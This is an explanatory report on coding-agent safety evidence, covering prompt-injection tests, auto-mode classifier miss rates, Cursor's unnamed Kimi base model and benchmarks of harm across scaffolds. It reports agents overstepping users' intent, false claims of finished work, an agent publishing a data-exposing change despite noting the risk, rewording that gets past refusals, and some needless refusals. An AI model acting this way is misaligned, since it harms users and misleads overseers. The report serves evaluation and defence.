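| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Anthropic |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | 17% missed | Anthropic |
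| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
| A dangerous command among ordinary approval requests | 1,053 | 11% missed by auto mode, 86% by people | A research vendor, for Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Not given | 12% missed before improvements, 7% after | Apollo Research, with Anthropic |
| Prompt injection | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | No successes against three Claude models | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |

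The 17% figure is the most useful one for a programmer worried about an overeager agent, because the actions came from real sessions. But it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The 17% is partly the result of a choice. The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which reduced the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic published the figures for both stages, so readers can see how much safety the company gave up for fewer interruptions. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions. Anthropic probably averaged several runs, but the article doesn't give their number.)

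In the study with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database, which may have made them careless. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

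Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, though this applies to the typical person who clicks through requests. In the earlier article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The article doesn't give the number of sessions.

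Apollo Research's figures, which fall from 12% to 7%, combine two sets of attacks. Apollo shared one set with Anthropic, which used it to improve the classifier, and kept the other secret. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

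Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside report, describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. Much of that spread probably reflects how hard the test cases were, so a programmer can learn very little from a rate published without a description of the cases.

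### A comparison of Claude Code and Codex

The injection test by Trajectory Labs is unusual because it covers two competing products, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, both current on 17 July 2026. The testers counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Anthropic gives the versions, permission modes, number of runs and definition of success, which is most of what a reader needs to judge the result.

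None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) in Auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time (137 of 720) in full-access mode.

The test is only weak evidence for auto mode, although Anthropic presents it as support. When the testers bypassed Claude Code's permission checks, the average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09%, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts. A fall from two successes to zero is too small to show what auto mode contributed. Codex's Auto-review had a clearer effect, preventing about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gap between the products seems to come mostly from the models. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, since both products used a browser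 connection built by Trajectory Labs instead of their own.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it, which is a reason to look for unequal treatment. The testers ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high", so the effort settings don't appear to have disadvantaged OpenAI's model. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tailor them to the models in the test.

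An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. At the 5.83% success rate measured for Codex, the chance would be about 59%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Some attacks may work nearly every time and others never, and an average of 5.83% would not show this. The same problem affects the zero for Claude. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could be at most about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%.

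Attackers who persist and adapt can succeed much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time in at least one setting.

### When the reports appear

The cards discussed here came out with their models. OpenAI dated the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card 18 November 2025 and published the card's web page a day later. It released the GPT-5.3-Codex card on launch day, 5 February 2026. Anthropic also released its cards at launch, with *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) on 1 September and the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September.

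Publishing on release day gives customers the results before they rely on the model, but it leaves little time for checking. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after publishing it. The changes, which the card lists, included removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating an outside research group's findings.

The tools change between model releases, and no card records those changes. Trajectory Labs tested versions from 17 July, and Anthropic published the results on 7 August. By then, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic notes that this could change the figures for Codex.

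Anthropic published its tests of auto mode a week before auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The published figures apply only to Claude Code.

### Google and other developers

Google makes both Gemini CLI and its underlying models, but the AI Agent Index cites test results only for the models. Even results for Gemini CLI itself would not automatically apply to its replacement, Antigravity CLI.

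The Index has no entries for coding tools from xAI, Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer, so its counts don't cover what those companies publish about their tools.

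## What companies that build on another company's model publish

Many companies sell coding tools built on another company's model. They write the scaffold, choose the default permissions and sometimes train the model further, but most of the public safety results come from the model's supplier. Customers usually find tests of the model and certificates for the company, but rarely a test of the finished tool.

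The table gives the evidence for Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed the two Grok models with Cursor. "Not checked" means that the answer is unknown, while "none" means that the document from that date contains no such result.

| Product | Date of evidence | Underlying model | Safety test results | Outside testers or auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
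| Composer 2, Cursor's model | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5, named only after launch | None in the technical report | None in the technical report |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | July 2026 | Named | Refusals, jailbreaks, hacking, biology, false claims of finished work | Mercor, Datacurve and others, for capability benchmarks |
| Grok 4.6 in Cursor | August 2026 | Named | Refusals, jailbreaks, hacking, biology | Mercor, Datacurve and others, for capability benchmarks |
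| GitHub Copilot | Mid-2025 for audits; GitHub's statement is undated | Not checked | A statement that red-teaming takes place, without findings | Audits, for business customers |
| Amazon Q Developer | Mid-2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Audits, for business customers |

The entries on audits come from *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025), a study of company documents. It found that the makers of five leading assistants, including GitHub and Amazon, provided third-party audits for their business plans. The study also cites a safety result that came from earlier work by outside academics, not from GitHub. In that work, Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of cases under certain conditions.

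Cognition, the maker of Devin, runs a benchmark called FrontierCode that measures whether a project's maintainers could merge an agent's pull request. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes results from it. Part of the grade is "scope discipline", meaning roughly that the agent changes only what the task calls for. This matters for safety because an agent that stays within its task has fewer chances to break something else, but a single combined score doesn't show how each model did on scope discipline.

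Neither the AI Agent Index nor AL-Maamari's study assesses Devin, Windsurf, Replit Agent, Amazon's Kiro or the open-source agent Cline. Saying that their makers publish no safety results would therefore be a guess.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model scored more than 60% on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, behind two configurations of GPT-5.4 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's launch post did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

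Users soon discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a programmer called Fynn found an internal identifier that referred to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's servers and posted it on X. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, a user asked the company to confirm or deny that it had used Kimi. The user also quoted Kimi's licence, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

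Moonshot was the first to confirm the connection. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor therefore had permission to use Kimi K2.5, but the statement doesn't establish whether the naming clause applied.

By 23 March Cursor had also confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi technology, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about a model's origins in future, according to Particle.news.

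The omission matters for safety because a customer who doesn't know the base model can't look up what its supplier or outside researchers found when they tested it. Those tests may still be relevant despite Robinson's figure, which measures how much training Cursor added. A behavior from the original training might survive a lot of later training on code or disappear after a little.

### What Cursor reported about Composer

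The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) appeared later in March. It openly names Kimi K2.5 and explains why the team chose it, but none of the criteria it lists concerns safety. The team compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on their knowledge of code libraries, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. The team also considered how efficiently the model would run on Cursor's infrastructure.

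The report contains no results on prompt injection, malicious requests, destructive actions or insecure code. It doesn't say whether Cursor ran such tests.

Cursor outlines some other tests but doesn't report how Composer 2 scored on them. An "eager editing" evaluation measures whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. Another measures how the model responds when a user interrupts it partway through a task. Both are closely related to whether an agent exceeds its authority. Cursor says it built these evaluations by choosing situations that bring out the behaviour and writing scoring rubrics.

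Cursor is also unusually well equipped to test the finished tool. During training, it ran its evaluations against a fixed version of its production servers and app so that the model would behave as it does for customers. The agents worked in virtual machines with full development environments, and all their internet traffic passed through a service that could enforce rules on each request. Cursor could presumably run a prompt injection test in the same setup by planting an instruction in one of the files. Its published scores measure only how well the model solves programming tasks.

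The results table mentions refusals once. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored each as zero. This is reasonable in a capability benchmark, but it means that the only safety behaviour in the table lowers the models' scores.

*A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush's summary of the work for Cursor's blog, names the base model, Kimi K2.5, in its first paragraph and gives only capability scores. Cursor had at first not named the base model. It corrected this within days but did not add any safety results.

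Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also gives Kimi K2.5 as its base. According to the newsletter, Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute. If Robinson counted the same way in March, Cursor's training grew from about three times the compute of the base to nearly six times. Any tests that Moonshot ran before releasing Kimi K2.5 predate all of that training.

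Customers would also have trouble matching a safety result to the model they are using. Cursor says it trains Composer on the reactions of real users and releases improved checkpoints (saved versions of the model) several times a day. A report on a test of "Composer 2" would need to give at least the test date to identify which version was tested.

### From Composer to Grok

SpaceX has since bought Cursor. Cursor is now harder to classify because it helps train models with SpaceXAI while still selling access to other companies' models.

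The first joint model, Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Forkast criticised SpaceXAI for releasing it without a model card or any safety benchmarks, but added that Cursor had put its own cybersecurity safeguards around the model. SpaceXAI's model card is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic released comparable cards for their own models at launch.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is mainly about capabilities, as the company says. Capability results fill pages 5 to 18. The safety sections, on pages 19 to 26, cover hacking, biology, jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm and behaviours such as flattery. No section title in this card or the Grok 4.6 card mentions prompt injection or destructive actions.

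SpaceXAI does report one test directly useful to programmers, although it appears among the coding benchmarks. FalseClaimBench measures whether an agent claims to have made edits, fixed bugs or run commands when it hasn't. The testers compare the agent's claims with the final state of the workspace, and the score is the percentage of claims that are fully true. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, Claude Opus 4.8 59% and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, 38%.

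A false report of this kind can get past human review, because a programmer who reads that all tests passed may merge the O'Brien fix without checking whether the agent ran them. By this measure, about one in six of Grok 4.5's reports was at least partly untrue, the lowest rate of the three models. The comparison with other models is weaker evidence, because SpaceXAI designed the benchmark and doesn't give the number of tasks. It also included only two competitors, although the card compares Grok 4.5 with OpenAI's models on most other coding benchmarks.

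The contents of the Grok 4.6 card, from 12 August, no longer list FalseClaimBench, so a customer can't see whether the newer model makes fewer false claims. OpenAI similarly left the tables on malware requests and prompt injection out of a later Codex card.

SpaceXAI tests a model's ability to hack separately from its willingness to do so for a customer. With its usual safeguards off, Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, close to the 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI measures refusals with its own HackerBench, which mixes harmful and legitimate requests and keeps the standard safeguards on. Separating the two tests is sensible, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look incapable of hacking. Five days after the date on the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected the card's results on HackerBench, self-harm and honesty, and recorded the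 corrections in a changelog.

The Grok 4.6 card includes a test of the model inside Cursor. Cursor ran its own CursorBench with its own scaffold, and Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% at its highest effort setting. This score is evidence of how well the model and scaffold write software together, but customers would learn more about their risks from a safety test in the same scaffold.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together. Its table compares the model with others on seven benchmarks, all of which measure capability. It refers readers to the model card for "safeguard evaluations".

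On 30 November 2026 Cursor changed its name to Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceXAI already had a terminal tool called Grok Build, and that tool now runs Cursor's software for coordinating agents. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards give several scores for the "Grok Build harness", which in July and August meant SpaceXAI's earlier scaffold, so those scores may not apply to the product now called Grok Build.

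### What customers get instead of safety results

Business customers often receive evidence that isn't given to individual programmers. AL-Maamari found that business contracts often include promises not to store prompts and outputs or train models on the customer's code. They also typically give access to SOC 2 reports, which are often unavailable on consumer plans.

In the more thorough version of a SOC 2 report, called Type 2, an auditor examines whether the company's controls worked over a period of months and lists the exceptions. The auditor might check whether employees who left the company lost their access promptly. If the company stores customers' private code, a lapse like this could leak it, so a clean report is useful evidence about one of the customer's risks. Companies usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

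Penetration testers write a detailed report for the company, which often shows customers only a letter summarising it. A useful letter names the testers and gives the dates, the scope and the number of serious problems still unfixed. For a coding agent, customers should check that the scope includes prompt injection.

If the company keeps its contractual promise to delete prompts and outputs immediately, an intruder on its servers will find less to steal. The promise does not stop an agent from sending a password from the programmer's own computer to an attacker.

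When a company refers readers to its supplier's system card, they can learn about the model, such as how it responds to requests for malware, but not about the scaffold around it. Cursor's customers can also switch between suppliers, and they need a different card each time they do.

Customers who see a private test result can act on it, but a confidentiality agreement may stop them from sharing it, and then other programmers can't use it to compare tools.

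Large customers can ask for more. A bank considering a coding agent could ask whether the penetration test included planted instructions, which version the testers used and how many attempts they made. It could make the purchase depend on the answers. A freelance programmer on a monthly plan doesn't have that leverage and has to rely on what the company publishes.

### A privacy scorecard of five assistants

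AL-Maamari's study shows what an outsider can learn mainly from company documents. It scores Amazon Q Developer, Claude, GitHub Copilot, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models on privacy. Its evidence dates from mid-2025 and includes privacy policies, terms of service, business agreements and technical documentation, as well as outside evidence such as audit reports, fines and data breaches.

The scorecard has 14 criteria in three categories. Data governance (A) has five, including consent for training and ownership of code. Technical safeguards (B) has five, including encryption, the filtering of secrets, and regular audits or penetration tests. Transparency and user control (C) has four, including clear retention periods and a public model card. An assistant gets 0 points for a criterion it doesn't meet, 1 for one it partly meets and 2 for one it fully meets.

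A legal expert and a data protection officer divided 100 points among the three categories according to how much each mattered for privacy. The final score is

100 × (0.325A + 0.425B + 0.25C),

where each letter is the category's result on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini scored 89.25, Claude 81.88, Copilot 78.75, Amazon Q Developer 72.38 and OpenAI's models 68.

The experts weighted the categories but not the individual criteria. If the criteria within a category count equally, each one is worth 6.5 points in A, 8.5 in B and 6.25 in C. The gap of about 3.1 points between Claude and Copilot then equals one step, from "partly" to "fully", on one transparency criterion. Reading one vague policy sentence differently could close it. The 21-point gap between Gemini and OpenAI is harder to explain by such a difference in reading.

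The experts also gave all 14 criteria the maximum rating for relevance. This confirms that none of the criteria was pointless, but there were only two experts and their ratings didn't vary, so the ratings can't show which criteria matter most.

The individual findings are more useful than the ranking. Four of the five assistants left it to users to keep passwords and access keys out of their prompts. This is harder with a coding agent, which opens files on its own and may read a password the programmer never typed. Only Claude required users to opt in before their code could be used for training, while the other four used code from free or consumer plans unless users opted out. AL-Maamari also found that court orders requiring OpenAI to retain data contradicted its promises to delete it.

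None of the 14 criteria measures any of the four failures that matter most in a coding agent. An assistant earns credit for regular audits, penetration tests and a model card, regardless of the test results or the card's contents. Copilot's score of 78.75 is therefore no evidence of how it responds to a malicious bug report.

The scores are also based on policies from mid-2025, and AL-Maamari notes that they may not apply to open-source or self-hosted tools. Some of the evidence, such as the audits, applies only to business plans, so a score can overstate an individual's protection.

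The study didn't test the software, so it can't show whether a tool behaves differently from its documentation. Inspecting network traffic can reveal such differences. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, a researcher describes telling SpaceXAI's original Grok Build terminal tool to read no files, then recovering the whole repository from what the tool had uploaded.

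## Why a test of the model cannot stand in for a test of the tool

A company that refers its customers to a supplier's system card assumes that the model will behave in the finished tool as it did in the supplier's tests. That assumption can fail because the scaffold determines how much damage a mistake by the model can do and can change how often the model makes one.

How much damage a model's mistake does depends partly on the tool's permissions. If the model obeys the instruction planted in the O'Brien bug report, an attentive programmer or a sandbox that blocks network access can still stop it from sending out the shop's passwords. If the tool has full access and needs no approvals, the same mistake sends them to the stranger.

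Tools and memory matter too. A model that can only edit files in one folder can't delete a live database, but the same model can if the scaffold lets it use a cloud provider's access token. If the scaffold saves notes between sessions, a planted instruction can get into them and affect later work. Many programmers never change the default settings, so those settings determine which protections they have. In the Trajectory Labs test, Codex's results differed greatly between its two permission modes, which shows how much such settings can matter.

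It takes experiments to find out whether the scaffold also changes how often the model makes mistakes. The most informative ones run the same model in several tools.

### One model in five coding agents

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding agents, 51 pairings in all. Its 212 tasks give the agent a chance to do harm, such as by leaking data, deleting protected files or switching off a security check. A program then checks files, databases and server logs to see whether the harm occurred.

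An agent can also avoid harm because it is too weak to complete the task. Each task therefore has a harmless version with the same workflow, and a task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four runs. For each of six models, the table shows the share of those tasks on which the model caused harm in at least one of four runs. This is higher than the share of individual runs that caused harm.

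| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | Not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | Not tested | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |

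GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest case. It completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so it was equally capable in each. Yet it caused harm on 28.4% of the tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. A customer who knew only the Mini-SWE-agent figure would badly underestimate the risk of using the model in Codex.

Mini-SWE-agent did better than Codex even though it has almost no safety layer. This is probably because Feng and colleagues switched off Codex's approvals and sandbox, as well as Claude Code's permission checks, and ran every agent in a container instead. The table therefore shows how the rest of the scaffold, such as its instructions and tools, affects the model, but not which product is safer with its protections on.

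Part of the difference may come from the scaffold's standing instructions. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, a user asked for a change that would let anyone download internal support files without logging in. Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. It then cited the instruction to work autonomously and the approval setting of "never", and published the change. In another Codex run, Kimi K3 interpreted the instruction differently and stopped.

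The instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. GLM-5.3 still caused harm on 45.5% of the tasks in Pi, and Kimi K3 did only 6.6 points worse in Codex than in Pi.

For the ten models other than GLM-5.3, the gap between the best and worst tools was 6 to 15 points. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The choice of model usually mattered more. In Claude Code, the rates ranged from 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 95.5% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so there is more reason for caution about Qwen's rank among the models than about the differences between tools.

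### The same question for agents in general

Benchmarks of general-purpose agents, which are not coding tools, also show large differences between scaffolds. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in three scaffolds. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds.

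An AI judge, GPT-5.4, scored these runs. Its verdicts on attack success agreed with rule-based checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs, so judge errors are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

With GLM-5.2, Nanobot had the fewest successful attacks of any scaffold, but malicious content remained in the agent's memory or settings after 18.8% of its runs, compared with 4.0% in Hermes. *HarnessSafe* (2026) focuses on this kind of lasting risk, with 328 cases on seven scaffolds, and found that changing either the scaffold or the model substantially changed how well the agent contained it.

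A good result for a scaffold with one model does not guarantee a good result with another, so a customer cannot simply find the safer scaffold and then choose any model. All four models in HarnessRisk did better in Nanobot than in OpenClaw. *ClawSafety* (2026) found the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with attacks succeeding 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The two benchmarks use different attacks as well as different models, so the reversal has more than one possible cause.

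### What agents refuse and what they do

Many model tests measure whether the model refuses a harmful request. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked what happened on the computer. They requested risky operations from an existing benchmark, first directly and then reworded to look like ordinary engineering work. A program examined the commands and file changes to see whether the agent had carried out the operation.

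They tested three research frameworks (ReAct, CodeAct and OpenCodeInterpreter) with several models. They also tested Codex with GPT-5.1 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 also ran in ReAct and CodeAct, so its results can be compared across three scaffolds. The figures below are for operations described in plain words.

| GPT-5.1 in | Refused when asked directly | Carried out when asked directly | Carried out after rewording |
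|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 85.9% | 11.8% | 40.3% |
| CodeAct | 48.7% | 24.1% | 40.2% |
| Codex | 13.7% | 80.4% | 100% |

Someone who had tested GPT-5.1 only in ReAct would have concluded that it refuses most dangerous requests, but in Codex it carried out most of them without any rewording. The differences were much smaller when the request contained ready-made code instead of a description, with refusal rates of 12.0% in ReAct, 29.7% in CodeAct and 17.2% in Codex.

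The tools may not have received the same requests, which weakens the comparison. Codex refused 98 code requests, or 17.2%, which implies a total of about 570, while the benchmark contains 750 operations. Codex's figures for plain-word requests fit a total of only 51, or a multiple of that. The gap between 11.8% and 80.4% is too large to be due to chance, but a different mix of requests might explain some of it.

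A low refusal rate can also make a tool look more harmful than it is. OpenCodeInterpreter with one small model refused 32.1% of direct code requests but carried out only 5.7%. It tried and failed at the other 62.1%. A more capable model in the same scaffold could complete many of those requests and cause harm.

Ge and colleagues use averages to summarise the difference between words and actions. For code, they report that agents refused 44.36% of direct requests but carried out 73.61% of the operations after rewording. For plain words, the figures are 28.02% and 53.93%. The refusal averages don't match the study's table, in which the 12 pairings with research frameworks average about 34% for code and 52% for plain words. The two figures in each comparison also come from different prompts, so the gap mostly shows that rewording works. The table's individual rows are better evidence than the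 averages.

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates attacks on coding agents. The program keeps a record of attacks that worked, chooses among several methods and tries again after a failure. It drew on 1,152 test cases, and the researchers used simulated environments to check the effects of risky code that the agents ran. Against research agents such as OpenCodeInterpreter, ReAct and MetaGPT, it succeeded more often and met fewer refusals than earlier attack methods.

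Guo and colleagues also report that their method exposed previously unidentified security risks in two commercial tools, Cursor and Codeium (since renamed Windsurf). This is good evidence that determined attackers could make those tools fail, but it doesn't show how often the products would fail in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues assume that no person reviews the agent's actions, and both products have changed a great deal since.

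In one of its examples, OpenCodeInterpreter's scaffold includes a filter that blocks certain dangerous commands, but other code with the same effect can get past it. A test of the model alone would reveal neither the filter nor the gap in it.

### Whether the code is secure

The scaffold also affects the quality of ordinary work. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects that covers 79 types of security weakness. Each task asks the agent to add a feature whose original, human-written version contained a vulnerability that the project later fixed. Separate tests check whether the new code works and whether it is secure.

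One study ran four models in three coding agents. With Claude Sonnet 4, the code worked in 57.0% of tasks in SWE-agent, 53.2% in OpenHands and 41.4% in Claude Code. It was both working and secure in 11.8% of tasks in SWE-agent and OpenHands, but only 5.9% in Claude Code. The same model therefore produced twice as many working and secure solutions in SWE-agent as in Claude Code, although the counts are small (22 and 11). With Kimi K2, Claude Code did better than SWE-agent on this measure, at 8.6% to 5.4%. The highest score for working and secure code was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent.

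These models date from 2025, but the results are still useful for comparing how much the model and the scaffold affect security. Zhao and colleagues found that, on tasks for which every model had produced working code, 18.3% to 30.4% of the solutions were secure, depending on the model. In the equivalent comparison of scaffolds, the range was 17.4% to 23.3%. The model therefore made about twice as much difference as the scaffold.

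A scaffold developer can probably make code only slightly more secure by adding a simple hint to the instructions. In SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of code that both worked and was secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. A real tool would rarely have this information in advance, so this is probably close to the most such a hint could achieve.

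### The case for model tests

Most coding tools use models from a few families, so a safer model can reduce risk in all of them at once. Feng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm on far fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 in all four tools where they tested both. The rate fell from 52.8% to 20.9% in Claude Code and from 65.2% to 28.7% in Mini-SWE-agent. Few scaffold developers could reduce risk this much across the whole market. Customers can look up such an improvement only if they know which model their tool uses, and Cursor's customers did not know this when Composer 2 launched.

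There is also evidence that model rankings often carry over from one agent loop to another. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project folders, then repeated 100 of the tasks in three different loops. The average rate of harmful runs barely changed (70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%), and the models ranked in a similar order each time (rank correlations of 0.825 to 0.890, where 1 means an identical order). The comparison varied the loop but not the approval prompts or sandboxes, so these results may not hold for products with different protections.

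*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found an even smaller effect for models in general. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models, with and without scaffolds, and the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation. Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety by less than two percentage points. But the benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, not destructive actions such as deleting a database. The averages also hid opposite effects. On the flattery test, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

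A supplier's results are therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between models, but a poor estimate of how often a particular tool will fail. The size of the error depends on the type of failure.

**Help to criminals** is the failure that model tests cover best. A criminal can choose a scaffold without safeguards, so much depends on what the model itself refuses. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 0.6% of the harmful requests in one standard benchmark and none in another. Excessive caution explains part of this, since the model also answered only 32.2% of the harmless requests in a third benchmark. Ge and colleagues also found that both the wording and the scaffold can change compliance, which is another reason not to take a low rate at face value.

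Model tests can also reveal a good deal about **insecure code**, as long as the tasks come from real projects. The model writes the code, and SusVibes found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. A tool that scans the code for vulnerabilities before accepting it could still do better than its model would alone.

A model test covers only part of the risk of prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 0.0% on two injection benchmarks, but when Hu and colleagues hid instructions in project files and tool outputs, 43.7% of its runs were harmful. Even an accurate rate for the model would leave out the effect of the tool's sandbox.

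Refusal tests are least informative about whether an agent will **exceed its authority or destroy data**, because the right response to a legitimate request is to carry it out safely. In the SABER tasks with no attacker and a reasonable request, 60.2% of Opus 4.6's runs were harmful. Hu and colleagues count a run as harmful even if the model only recommends an unsafe action, and they exclude runs in which it failed or refused needlessly. SABER can measure the model's tendency to take dangerous shortcuts, but the outcome also depends on what the tool allows. In the PocketOS case, no benchmark of Opus 4.6 would have revealed the overly broad access token or the missing confirmation step. A test of Cursor with a similar token within reach could have shown whether the tool would stop the model from using it.

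## How outside testing is arranged and what reaches the public

Anyone can test a released coding tool without asking its developer. Outsiders need the developer's agreement to test one before release or to examine its safeguards from the inside. The terms of that agreement set who does the testing, what the testers see, how long they have and how much they may publish. Most published terms concern AI models, or agents in general, rather than finished coding tools.

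### Choosing and paying the tester

The developer usually chooses the tester. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the outside testing arrangements for one model from each of eight companies. Much of its information comes from a survey that the companies filled in themselves.

| Company and model | Testers named | Deepest access | Longest access | Who publishes |
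|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | An early version | Not given | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | A version without filters or refusal training | 2 to 3 weeks | Testers, but only with approval if they tested before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google DeepMind's staff write the reports |
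| xAI, Grok 4 | None | A version without filters or refusal training | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | A version without filters or refusal training | Not given | Testers, without approval once the model is out |

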